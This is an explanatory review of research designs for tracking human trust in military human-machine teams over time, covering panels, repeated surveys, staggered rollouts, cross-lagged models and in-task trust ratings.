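# Longitudinal designs for tracking trust in military human-machine teams

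## Trust, reliance and why a single measurement misleads

A human-machine team is a group in which people share a task with a machine that can sense, advise or act with some independence. Armed forces have worked with autopilots and automated missile defences for decades, and they want to go much further. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes American plans for Army resupply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned vehicles follow, and for cheap autonomous drones that fly alongside Air Force fighters. Many of the machines are less visible decision aids, which recommend, rank, warn or draft and leave the decision to a person.

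How well people use a machine teammate depends partly on how much they trust it, and that trust changes with use. A longitudinal study tracks the change by measuring trust several times over hours, weeks or years. The usual alternative is a single measurement, typically a questionnaire at the end of a session.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something if it fails. Many researchers don't define trust at all. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found a definition in only 22, ten of which used Lee and See's.

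Vereschak and colleagues argue that if participants have nothing to lose, a researcher is measuring confidence and not trust. Twelve of the studies they collected put nothing at stake, and most of the others used game points or imaginary accidents. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in a system's conclusions and its ability to do its tasks. That definition does not mention exposure to harm, so it is too loose by Vereschak's standard. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, report the view that the word "trust" does not apply to machines at all, because trust requires a judgement about motives and machines have none. They still use the word, but require only positive expectations of the machine's behaviour. Lee and See's definition also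 avoids the objection, since it requires only a goal, some uncertainty and something to lose.

Reliance means leaving a task to the machine or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it because there is no alternative. Soldiers may also be under orders to use the equipment, in which case their reliance reveals very little about their trust.

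Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well it performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Judging calibration requires knowing both the person's trust and the machine's performance, either of which can change. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 may be too high, too low or about right, depending on how well the machine was working at the time. Lee and See also care about how closely trust follows changes in capability, which they call temporal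 specificity and which nobody can observe from a single rating.

### Three layers and three phases

*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 2002 to mid-2013 and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust comes from past experience and from using the system itself.

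Pearson et al. (2016) found effects of two of the layers, situational and dispositional trust, in a military task. The 126 participants chose convoy routes with advice from a human source and an automated one. Trust in the automated source fell as workload rose, and people with higher dispositional trust trusted both sources more.

The balance of influences on trust shifts over time, which makes trust harder to measure. Drawing on research into trust between people, Lee and See write that disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship develops. If the same is true of trust in machines, a rating given after half an hour with an unfamiliar system reflects a good deal about the person, while one given after three months reflects more about the machine, so the two ratings would mean rather different things even on the same scale.

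Disposition to trust is itself hard to interpret from one survey. Konaev and colleagues cite a poll of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people did. A single round of polling can't show whether the difference is generational, in which case resistance should fade as the younger cohorts fill the ranks, or an effect of age, in which case senior commanders will remain warier than their juniors.

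Researchers usually divide the development of learned trust into three phases, formation, violation and repair. During formation, people learn from the outcomes of using the machine. A violation is an error or unwanted act by the machine that lowers their trust. Repair is anything done afterwards to restore it. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, list apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) adds better performance to the list, and names severity, frequency and the machine's perceived intentions as influences on the effects of a violation. The phases can recur and need not come in order. Over six months a crew may go through several violations, and a large software update may send it back to something like formation.

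### Two operators, one rating

Suppose two operators both rate a decision aid at 5 out of 7 at the end of an exercise, but on the first day one had rated it 3 and the other 7. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) graph a similar case in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, with two lines that meet at one moment but have different shapes before and after it.

An analyst who has only the two 5s cannot know what comes next. Both operators may be settling on 5 after starting with opposite mistakes about how good the aid is, in which case no action is needed. Or one may still be losing trust while the other gains it, so that in another month the ratings will be 3 and 7. In that case, someone should find out what is going wrong for the first operator and whether the second is becoming complacent. A report of group averages would show no change, because the pair's mean was 5 on the first day and is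 5 now. Seeing the movement requires linking each person's answers over time, which not every repeated survey does.

There is reason to think the two would treat the next fault differently, although the evidence is less tidy than the example. Vereschak and colleagues cite research in which people who had bad earlier experiences with a system were more likely to overreact to a new error, because it confirmed what they already expected. Lee and See write that trust can be quite robust when it has several foundations, such as a good record plus an understanding of how the system works, but can be volatile when it has only one. An operator whose trust rose from 3 to 5 while learning how the system behaves might therefore keep trusting it after a fault that would end the trust of a colleague who started out expecting perfection.

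Chung and Yang, however, describe an experiment on taking over from an automated vehicle in which one group of participants began with higher trust, lost it more slowly after violations and recovered more of it. On that evidence, the operator who started at 7 might be the more forgiving one. In an early model by the engineers John Lee and Neville Moray, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, a person's trust depends on their previous rating, the system's output and whether a fault has just occurred. Earlier history matters only through that previous rating, so the model would predict the same reaction from both operators. Single measurements cannot show which of these accounts is right.

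Timing is a more mundane and probably more common problem. Lee and Moray based their model on a 1992 experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose gradually while a pump worked, then dropped sharply when it failed on trial 26, and again on trial 40. A researcher who asked only once would have reported that participants trusted the pump if they asked just before trial 26, and that participants distrusted it if they asked just after.

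End-of-session questionnaires are especially likely to mislead because a mistake late in the session can colour the answers, as Vereschak and colleagues warn. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) compared the usual post-experiment questionnaire with the average area under each person's trust curve, roughly the mean of their ratings throughout. The average was the better measure of trust across the whole experience.

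A single measurement can also mislead when comparing different kinds of machine. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) cites a review in which trust in intelligent robots tended to start low and rise, while trust in AI without a body tended to start high and fall. A study that compared a ground robot with planning software only in the first hour would probably find more trust in the software, but that difference may not last.

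### How many studies measure trust only once

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) complained that most research on trust between people measured it at a single point in time. Yang and colleagues (2021) made the same complaint about research on trust in automation. Neither team reported what share of studies did this.

Vereschak and colleagues counted 55 studies that used questionnaires in their collection, which runs to the beginning of January 2021. The questionnaires were timed as follows.

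| When participants answered | Studies (of 55) |
|---|---|
| After using the system | 22 |
| After each experimental condition | 13 |
| After each trial | 13 |
| After each block of trials | 6 |
| Before and after using the system | 5 |
| Before using the system | 3 |

The rows add up to 62, so some of the 55 studies appear in more than one row. At most 25 studies (45 per cent) took a single reading, before or after use. This was the most common approach, but not a majority. Adding the studies that took one reading per condition, for example one for an accurate version of the system and one for an inaccurate version, brings the total to at most 38 (69 per cent). The familiar claim that most studies measure trust once is true only if it includes these studies.

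Participants in the collected studies spent an average of about 34.5 minutes interacting with the system, and 29 of the studies lasted an hour or less in total. In 49 of the 83 papers, participants had no previous experience with either the system or the task. Most of the findings therefore describe new users in their first half-hour with a system.

Asking more often does not by itself solve this. Chung and Yang collected 100 trust ratings from each of 130 people who were searching drone images for threats with the help of an automated detector. The ratings allowed them to separate people whose trust fluctuated from people who never trusted the detector much. But each trial lasted ten seconds, so the 100 ratings cover less than 17 minutes of work. Studies that track trust over long periods are much rarer than studies that measure it repeatedly.

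The count has limits as a guide to military research. It is nearly six years old, and 79 of the 83 papers come from conference proceedings, mostly in computing. But more recent evidence suggests the pattern has lasted. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) writes that most empirical work on AI-assisted decisions still tests people within single sessions and measures results immediately afterwards. De Jong notes a growing number of exceptions, including a field study of logistics professionals, but gives no new count.

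### Why duration matters in military use

Crews and staffs work with a system for months, but the evidence behind a decision to field it often comes from only days of use. An operator who uses a decision aid for an hour a day passes the average exposure in Vereschak and colleagues' collection of studies within the first day. Such studies cannot show what happens to trust after that, including how it changes after the first serious fault.

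The machine's performance may change too. Konaev and colleagues warned in 2021 that machine learning systems did well in stable test conditions but could not yet reliably handle new ones, and that an adversary could deliberately make the systems fail. Where that still holds, a system may perform worse in operations than it did in its trial. Operators whose trust was well calibrated at the trial would then trust the system too much if their trust stayed the same.

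Konaev and colleagues found that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. The programmes tended instead to build trust into the system through features such as transparency and reliability that engineers can specify in advance and certify by testing. Those features are necessary, but testing before fielding cannot show what a crew will think of the system in its fourth month of use. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* reports that in 2022 a committee of the US National Academies, working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, called for models of how trust changes over time. Konaev and colleagues want more experiments under operational conditions, and Balis and O'Neill want more in training and exercises.

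A short trial can mislead a commander, who may field a system because crews rated it highly in the first week, only for them to stop using it by the third month. The commander may also reject a system with low early ratings that crews would have come to trust.

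## Panels, repeated surveys and reconstructed records: what each design can show

A researcher who measures trust more than once has to decide whose trust to measure and how far apart to take the readings. Both choices depend on the question, which might be about a crew's reaction to a fault, for example, an operator's attitude after six months or the mood of a whole force. Five designs cover most of the possibilities. In the table, a wave is one round of measurement.

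| Design | Who answers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings within one session | One group of participants | After each trial, minutes or seconds apart |
| Panel | The same people at every wave, with linked answers | Days, weeks or months apart |
| Repeated cross-section | A new sample of the same population at every wave | Often a year apart |
| Measurement burst | The same people at every wave | Several times a day during an exercise, then every few weeks until the next |
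| Retrospective reconstruction | People who took part in past operations | Afterwards, while they review recordings |

### Repeated ratings within one session

Measuring trust repeatedly within a single session is the cheapest way to follow it, and the best way to see how it responds to particular events. Yang and colleagues ran 40 trials in a session of about half an hour, and report that participants in the laboratory completed the trials themselves in just under nine minutes on average. With readings that close together, a researcher can match each one to what the machine has just done, and work out how far trust falls after an error and how many correct answers it takes to recover.

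Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, used longer trials and fewer ratings. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two, in random order. The software logged when the automation was on, and the aviators filled in a 12-item trust checklist after each trial. Because every aviator experienced both levels of reliability, Ranes and colleagues could compare each person's results across the two, and they found that the aviators used the automation about equally often at both.

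The aviators may not have cared about the difference, or five minutes may have been too short for them to notice it. A study that ends the same afternoon cannot show whether they would have noticed after a week, or whether trust lost in the third trial would have come back by the next morning. Slow changes in trust within a session are also hard to interpret, because people get tired, bored and better at the task while they are learning about the machine.

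### Panels

A panel follows the same people over a long period and links their answers, so it can show who gained trust, who lost it and when. It also supplies the data for growth models, which fit a curve to each person's ratings.

Panels vary widely in size. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* followed 12 people through a training session and four test sessions, all on different days within a month. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Ratings of the model's competence rose by about 0.14 points per session.

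That figure covers only people who finished. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 108 later dropped out. If people whose opinion of the model was falling were more likely to quit, the true rise was smaller.

A panel study also has to measure time, either by calendar date or by how much each person has used the system. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used a decision aid on seven days of their choice within a 14-day window. One driver could reach the seventh day of use in a week while another took two weeks and had more time to forget what they had learned. The same will happen in a squadron where some crews fly twice as often as others. An analyst should probably try both measures, because lining up the ratings by date shows the effect of an event that hit everyone at once, such as a software update, while lining them up by sorties flown shows the effect of experience.

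### Repeated cross-sections

Anonymous surveys are usually repeated surveys rather than panels, because researchers cannot link a person's answers from one round to the next. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) describes yearly surveys of 142, 100 and then 77 US Air Force F-16 pilots about a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. It does not report linking individual pilots' answers.

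The average in a repeated survey can change because respondents change their minds or because the group of respondents changes. For example, in a unit of 100, 60 sceptics might rate their trust in a decision aid at 3 and 40 supporters might rate it at 6, giving a mean of (60 × 3 + 40 × 6) / 100 = 4.2. If 40 of the sceptics leave by the second year and nobody changes their mind, the mean rises to (20 × 3 + 40 × 6) / 60 = 5.0.

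A panel would show that all 60 people who stayed gave the same rating both times, so the mean rose by 0.8 on the seven-point scale only because the group answering had changed. Without the panel, the rise would look like a success for the aid or for the training that came with it. Even if each of the 60 had dropped half a point, the mean would still have risen, from 4.2 to 4.5.

With linked answers, an analyst can split the change in the mean into three parts:

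- the change among people who stayed (here, 5.0 − 5.0 = 0)
- the effect of departures, which is the stayers' first-year mean minus everybody's first-year mean (5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8)
- the effect of arrivals, which is everybody's second-year mean minus the stayers' second-year mean (here 0, since nobody joined)

A repeated cross-section gives only the total. Asking people how long they have served in the unit helps a little, because the analyst can then exclude newcomers from the second year's results. But the first year's answers are anonymous, so the analyst can't identify the people who were about to leave, and in this example they account for the whole rise.

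The 5.0 figure is still correct, and it is the number a commander needs to know how the current crews regard the aid. A panel that followed only the original members would miss the newcomers. But the rise is not evidence that individual crew members came to trust the aid more.

### Measurement bursts

Military use is uneven. A crew may work with a system all day during a week of exercises and then hardly use it for two months. A measurement burst design matches this schedule by collecting several ratings a day during the exercise and one every few weeks between exercises.

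A measurement-burst design, with repeated measurements during each exercise, separates changes in trust during use from changes between uses. Suppose a crew's trust rises from 4.5 to 5.5 during one exercise, falls to 4.8 by the start of the next and then rises to 5.6. A questionnaire given only at the end of each exercise would record 5.5 and 5.6, suggesting that trust had barely changed. The burst measurements would show that the crew lost most of its gain between exercises and then regained it, which might matter a good deal if the next use is a real operation.

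Some evidence suggests that trust does slip in this way. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* asked drivers to rate their trust in a reliable system before and after each of several drives. Trust rose a little over the early drives and then levelled off, but the paired ratings also showed declines between drives. An earlier study with one rating per session could not have detected these. The declines were small, though, and the gaps in a military training calendar are likely to be much longer than those between the drives.

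The sparse ratings are the weak point. If trust falls during a two-month gap, a monthly question can date the fall only to within a month and probably can't identify the cause. Comparing ratings from the field with ratings from barracks can also mislead. Given the workload effect that Pearson et al. found, a crew may rate a system lower in the middle of an exercise simply because they are busy. Comparing the first morning of one exercise with the first morning of the next is safer.

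### Reconstruction from recordings

If researchers did not ask about trust at the time, they can later show participants recordings of what they did and ask how much they trusted the machine at each point. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* with three engineers and two pilots from Canadian flight tests conducted from 2021 to 2023. The participants rated their past trust from 0 to 1 while reviewing cockpit video and flight data.

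Asking pilots to rate their past trust while they watch a recording of the flight avoids interrupting them in the cockpit, and it can link a change in trust to a particular gust or control movement. It can also make use of years of recordings that engineers made for other purposes. However, the ratings are present judgements of a past attitude. A pilot watching a tense approach knows that the aircraft landed safely, and may remember more confidence than they had.

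Reconstructed trust ratings can also be circular. Wang and colleagues' participants based their ratings partly on how often and when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so those ratings cannot show that low trust makes pilots disengage it. Reconstruction is useful for choosing which moments a later study should examine, but it is a poor way to test whether trust drives behaviour.

### What a comparison group adds

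Suppose a well-run panel finds that operators' trust in a new decision aid rose from 4.0 to 4.9 over six months. Using the aid may have raised their trust, but other things may have changed over the same period. The developer may have fixed bugs, a new commander who likes the aid may have arrived, and everyone may have become more comfortable with AI in general. If everyone in the panel uses the aid, the panel cannot separate the effect of use from the effects of these other changes.

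A comparison group of similar people without the aid can separate the effect of using it from other changes over the same period. If the comparison group's ratings rose from 4.0 to 4.5 while the users' ratings rose by 0.9, then 0.5 of the users' rise would have happened anyway, and about 0.4 can be attributed to using the aid. This assumes that both groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without the aid, which is more plausible if a lottery decided who received it.

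Trust is hard to compare between users and non-users, because people who have never used an aid can rate only its reputation. Their 4.5 and the users' 4.9 are therefore not quite ratings of the same thing. Lyons reports that stories of aircraft the collision-avoidance system had saved spread widely among pilots, and such stories would reach a comparison squadron too. Measures that mean the same in both groups, such as trust in automation generally, workload or errors on the task, are worth adding.

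The choice of comparison also determines what a study can explain. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, one that remembered earlier conversations or one that had a summary of the user's survey answers. Perceived competence, usefulness and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation did not cause the rise. They attribute it to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but all three groups used a chatbot every day, so the design cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of the passage of five days or growing familiarity with the questionnaire. A fourth group that used the chatbot only on the first and last days would have helped.

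After the first session, people using the chatbot with survey-based personalisation reported being less willing to take its advice than people using the ordinary one, by 0.39 points. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, so roughly half of it remained by the fifth. A one-day experiment would have found the initial gap but missed that it was shrinking.

### Staggered introduction

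It is hard to ask a commander to withhold a useful system from some units for the sake of a study. Staggered introduction avoids this problem because every unit gets the system, but on different dates. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe it as a rollout in random order over several periods, and recommend it where practical or financial limits prevent supplying everyone at once. They found only 12 studies that had used the design or planned to.

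In a hypothetical study, four squadrons answer a survey every three months. Squadron A receives the system right after the first survey, B after the second, and so on. The table shows how many months each squadron has had the system at each survey.

| | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squadron A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Squadron B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
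| Squadron C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Squadron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Reading down a column compares squadrons on the same date with different amounts of experience, so a software update or a change in the news affects them all alike. Reading along a row compares a squadron with its own past, which removes lasting differences between squadrons but mixes the effect of experience with everything else that changed over time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls these vertical and horizontal comparisons, and only the vertical ones preserve the benefit of the random order. Reading along a diagonal compares squadrons with the same amount of experience on different dates. If squadron D is much more trusting after three months than squadron A was, then the system has improved, its reputation has improved, or the two squadrons differed from the start.

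In the table, every squadron has the system at month 12, so A's full year of use can't be compared with a squadron that lacks it. The longest exposure with a clean comparison is nine months, and that compares only one squadron with one other. Four squadrons can be drawn in only 24 orders, and the keenness of an unusually keen squadron drawn early could easily be mistaken for an effect of the system, so a real study needs more units.

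Armed forces that field equipment in batches already have the phased rollout that a stepped wedge trial needs. If the factory delivers enough sets for one squadron each quarter, the other squadrons have to wait whether or not anyone studies them. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* treats whether groups would have to wait anyway as the main ethical test. If the rollout is meant to measure the effect, delaying it for some groups is justified only when there is real doubt about the benefit. If it is meant to deliver the benefit and has to be phased, the design is legitimate and gives better evidence than most evaluations without random assignment.

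Researchers need the force to randomize the order in which units receive the machines. Otherwise, it will probably start with the units that are about to deploy or that have the most enthusiastic commanders, and early and late squadrons will differ in more than their dates. A compromise is to group the units, for example by whether they deploy this year, and randomize the order within each group. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* considers such stratification often feasible. Keeping the dates secret is less realistic. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, groups ideally would not know when their turn is coming, but in practice they may want to know so that they can prepare. Squadrons that are preparing are already forming opinions before the machines arrive.

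With staggered introduction, researchers can measure the same people at each step (a panel), different people (repeated cross-sections) or a mixture. Most military units would be what *Designing a stepped wedge trial* calls an open cohort, in which people join and leave during the study. Sceptics who leave can therefore distort the results of this design too, unless researchers link each person's answers across steps.

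The analysis must allow for time because more squadrons have the system at the end than at the beginning. If trust in automation is rising everywhere, a simple comparison of ratings with and without the system will include that general rise in the system's apparent effect. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten analyses by medical researchers, published between 2010 and 2014. Only six reported how the outcome changed over time, and one made no allowance for time.

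### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Suppose operators who trust a decision aid more in March use it more in April. Their trust may have led them to use it. But they may already have been using it heavily in February and come to trust it as a result. Or both trust and use may reflect something else, such as a general liking for technology or a workstation that runs the software well.

Trust in automation may also be unrelated to its use. Ranes and colleagues found that neither the aviators' general propensity to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. With 17 people, this is weak evidence that no link exists. The ratings were also poorly timed for showing that trust causes use, because the aviators gave them after the trial in which their use was recorded. Even a strong correlation could have meant that using the automation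 shaped their trust in it.

Cross-lagged panel models try to settle the direction with data from several waves. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

- trust now = *a* × earlier trust + *b* × earlier use + a remainder
- use now = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier trust + a remainder

The coefficients *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged effects. A positive *d* means that among operators with the same earlier use, those who trusted the aid more later used it more. If *d* is large and *b* is near zero, an analyst might conclude that trust drives use. Akbulut and colleagues suggest using such models to test whether changes in how people see an AI system precede changes in how they behave towards it.

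The main objection to the cross-lagged panel model is that, if people differ in stable, trait-like ways, it mixes those differences with changes within a person (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015, *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*). Its estimates may then show an effect that does not exist, the wrong direction of influence or even the wrong sign.

A regression can show that trust affects later use even when it doesn't. Suppose every operator has a fixed liking for technology that raises both trust and use and accounts for half the variation in each. The other half is random fluctuation from month to month, and changes in trust never affect use. Trust and use still correlate at 0.5, both within a month and from one month to the next, and so does use in one month with use in the next. Regressing use on the previous month's trust and use then gives a standardized coefficient for trust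 of *d* = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 1/3. By symmetry, the estimated effect of use on later trust is also 1/3, though both true effects are zero. Controlling for earlier use doesn't prevent this, because one month's use is only a rough measure of an operator's fixed liking, and earlier trust carries additional information about it.

This problem seems to be common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to random pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found that it almost always indicated a causal effect.

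Hamaker and colleagues' alternative, the random-intercept model, splits each score into three parts. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* describes these as the group's mean at that wave, the person's stable distance from the mean, and the remainder at that wave. If the group mean is 4.5, an operator who usually sits one point above it and is 0.3 below their usual level this month will give a rating of 4.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 5.2. The model estimates lagged effects only among the remainders. It therefore tests whether an operator who trusts the aid more than they usually do goes on to use it more than they usually do. In the imaginary unit above, the model would correctly find no such effect.

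In real data, people's stable levels can be much more strongly linked than their changes over time. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* applied the random-intercept model to couples in China, the United States and England. Husbands' and wives' stable levels of depression correlated at between 0.31 and 0.52. But a change in one spouse was followed by a change in the other only in the English data, with standardised effects of just 0.03 and 0.06. When the analysts handled missing answers by another method, small effects appeared in the American data too. If the way missing answers are handled can change the result for settled couples, it could certainly do so for a military unit whose members keep rotating out.

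The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of data, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes, and it can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four, according to work cited in *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*. Many military panels would struggle to meet these requirements. Methodologists disagree about whether the model should be the default. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, argues that the defences of the older cross-lagged panel model fail, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disputes that conclusion. For trust in a machine, the objection to the older model looks decisive, because people clearly differ in their general tendency to trust automation, and the practical question is usually what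 happens when a given operator's trust changes.

Neither model accounts for causes that change over time. A bad software update in April may lower trust at once and use a few weeks later, even if the drop in trust did not cause the drop in use. The spacing of the waves also matters. *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2024) examines effects that take place within a single wave. If an operator loses trust in an aid at ten o'clock and switches it off five minutes later, a monthly survey will show trust and use falling together, and no lagged coefficient can recover the order.

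## Asking about trust many times: instruments, timing and side effects

Tracking trust over time means asking people the same questions repeatedly, usually while they have more important things to do. A crew can't fill in a long questionnaire during a mission. They can answer a single question in a few seconds, but it covers trust less thoroughly and the answers are harder to check.

### Long questionnaires and short ones

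The best-known questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the rest mostly express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), Jian's team found that people treated words for trust and distrust as opposites. The team therefore advised researchers to reverse the distrust ratings and combine all 12 ratings into one score.

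Answering the checklist's 12 questions interrupts a task and may influence it, so researchers usually wait until the task ends. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-item version for repeated use, which covers only confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. In its first test, the short version predicted people's intention to follow an assistant's advice nearly as well as the full checklist did (standardised coefficients of 0.75 and 0.83, respectively). But participants in these studies only read a description of a machine and rated their trust once, so the short version still needs to be tested with repeated use.

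The three items also overlap heavily. In Wright and colleagues' data, answers to the matching checklist items correlate at between 0.78 and 0.88, so one answer largely predicts the other two, which is a reason to ask only one question. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list two objections to a single item: it can't separate the different aspects of trust, and each person answers it using their own definition. But it is quick enough to use mid-mission, and an operator with several machines can rate each one. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single item in a medical triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust.

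General questionnaires may miss what matters to soldiers. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, therefore wrote one for the US Army, with questions that compare an armed machine with a "battle buddy". Their analysis sorted the answers into four groups, one of which made little sense. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and they plan to improve it. Revising questions is sensible during development, but doing so midway through a panel study would make earlier and later scores impossible to compare.

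### The Continuous Online Numerical Score

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that kept a single trust rating on the screen throughout the task. The rating, called the Continuous Online Numerical Score, ran from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). Participants pressed one key to raise it by a point, another to lower it and a third to keep it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating. The researchers analysed data from 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military. In four 12-minute missions, participants directed simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors, while the software suggested flight paths that alternated between good and poor in three-minute blocks.

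Participants were more likely to accept suggestions without checking them when their latest trust rating was high. But they checked about four-fifths of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 unread, so there were few cases of blind acceptance to analyse. The ratings did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) collected trust ratings from 28 participants in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and half had almost no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences in four missions of up to 15 minutes. The rating scale was on a tablet in the cockpit and blinked after 45 seconds to request a rating. The average rating was 3.82 in missions where the system's advice was good or started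 well, and 2.37 in the others. Ratings correlated at 0.59 with a questionnaire that was given after each mission.

The score did not significantly predict how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed the advice, although the paper's discussion section says it was related to performance. The post-mission questionnaire correlated with both, at 0.41 and 0.48, but it isn't necessarily the better measure of trust. Participants learned during the mission whether their decisions were right, so their opinion of the aircraft at the end may partly have reflected how well they had done.

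Scielzo and Lin also report that the first few recommendations in a mission set the level of trust, which barely changed when the advice got better or worse. The paper's text and its table of missions differ on which of two missions began with good advice. The text is probably right, since otherwise participants would have given high ratings to advice that was always wrong, but both this finding and the gap between 3.82 and 2.37 depend on the text being right. CAE, which employed both researchers and most of the earlier team, funded the F-16 study, so an independent test would be useful.

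### How often to ask

A survey at fixed times can show that trust has changed but not which event changed it. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) suggests letting people give a rating whenever they choose, which links the change to what the robot has just done. This works only if people give ratings. Hartzler and colleagues' participants could update their ratings at any time, but they too often ignored even the prompts until a researcher reminded them. The reminders added an unknown amount of workload.

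Ratings taken at a fixed interval have to be close enough together to catch a drop in trust before trust recovers. Suppose a fault lowers trust by 2 points, and half of the remaining loss comes back every 10 minutes. The loss is 1 point after 10 minutes, 0.5 after 20 and 0.25 after 30. If half a point is the smallest drop a researcher can distinguish from noise, a rating must come within 20 minutes of the fault. The fault may happen just after a rating, so the interval can't be longer than 20 minutes.

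More generally, for a drop *D*, a half-life *h* and a smallest detectable drop *m*, the longest safe interval between ratings is *h* × log₂(*D*/*m*). Here that is 10 × log₂(2/0.5) = 20 minutes. A five-minute interval would be better for describing the recovery, because it gives about four readings before the drop becomes too small to detect. Nobody knows the half-life in advance, so a short pilot study with very frequent ratings is worthwhile.

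The burden of answering limits how often researchers can ask about trust. A rating every 20 minutes means 24 ratings in an eight-hour exercise day. These take two minutes in total if each takes five seconds, but 24 minutes if each is a one-minute checklist. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* tested how often researchers can prompt people about their mood in daily life. More frequent prompts felt more burdensome, but people answered them just as reliably and their answers varied just as much. This is mildly reassuring, but an operator who answers a prompt may have to look away from a threat display, which is much riskier than ignoring a question about mood.

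A sensible compromise is to ask one question often and give the full checklist rarely. Yang and colleagues' participants gave ratings during the 40 trials and then completed two longer trust scales at the end. In the field, software could also trigger a question soon after it logs a fault. It should also trigger questions when there has been no fault, or crews will learn that a question means a fault.

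### What a survey before and after an exercise misses

Suppose two crews each use a drone during a four-day exercise, and both drones lose their signal on the second morning. The table shows each crew's average trust on a seven-point scale.

| | Before | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Crew B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

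A survey given only before and after the exercise would record no change in either crew. It would miss the period of about two days in which crew B may have double-checked everything or left the drone in its case. It would also miss that crew A may not have noticed the fault or taken it seriously, which could be the more dangerous reaction.

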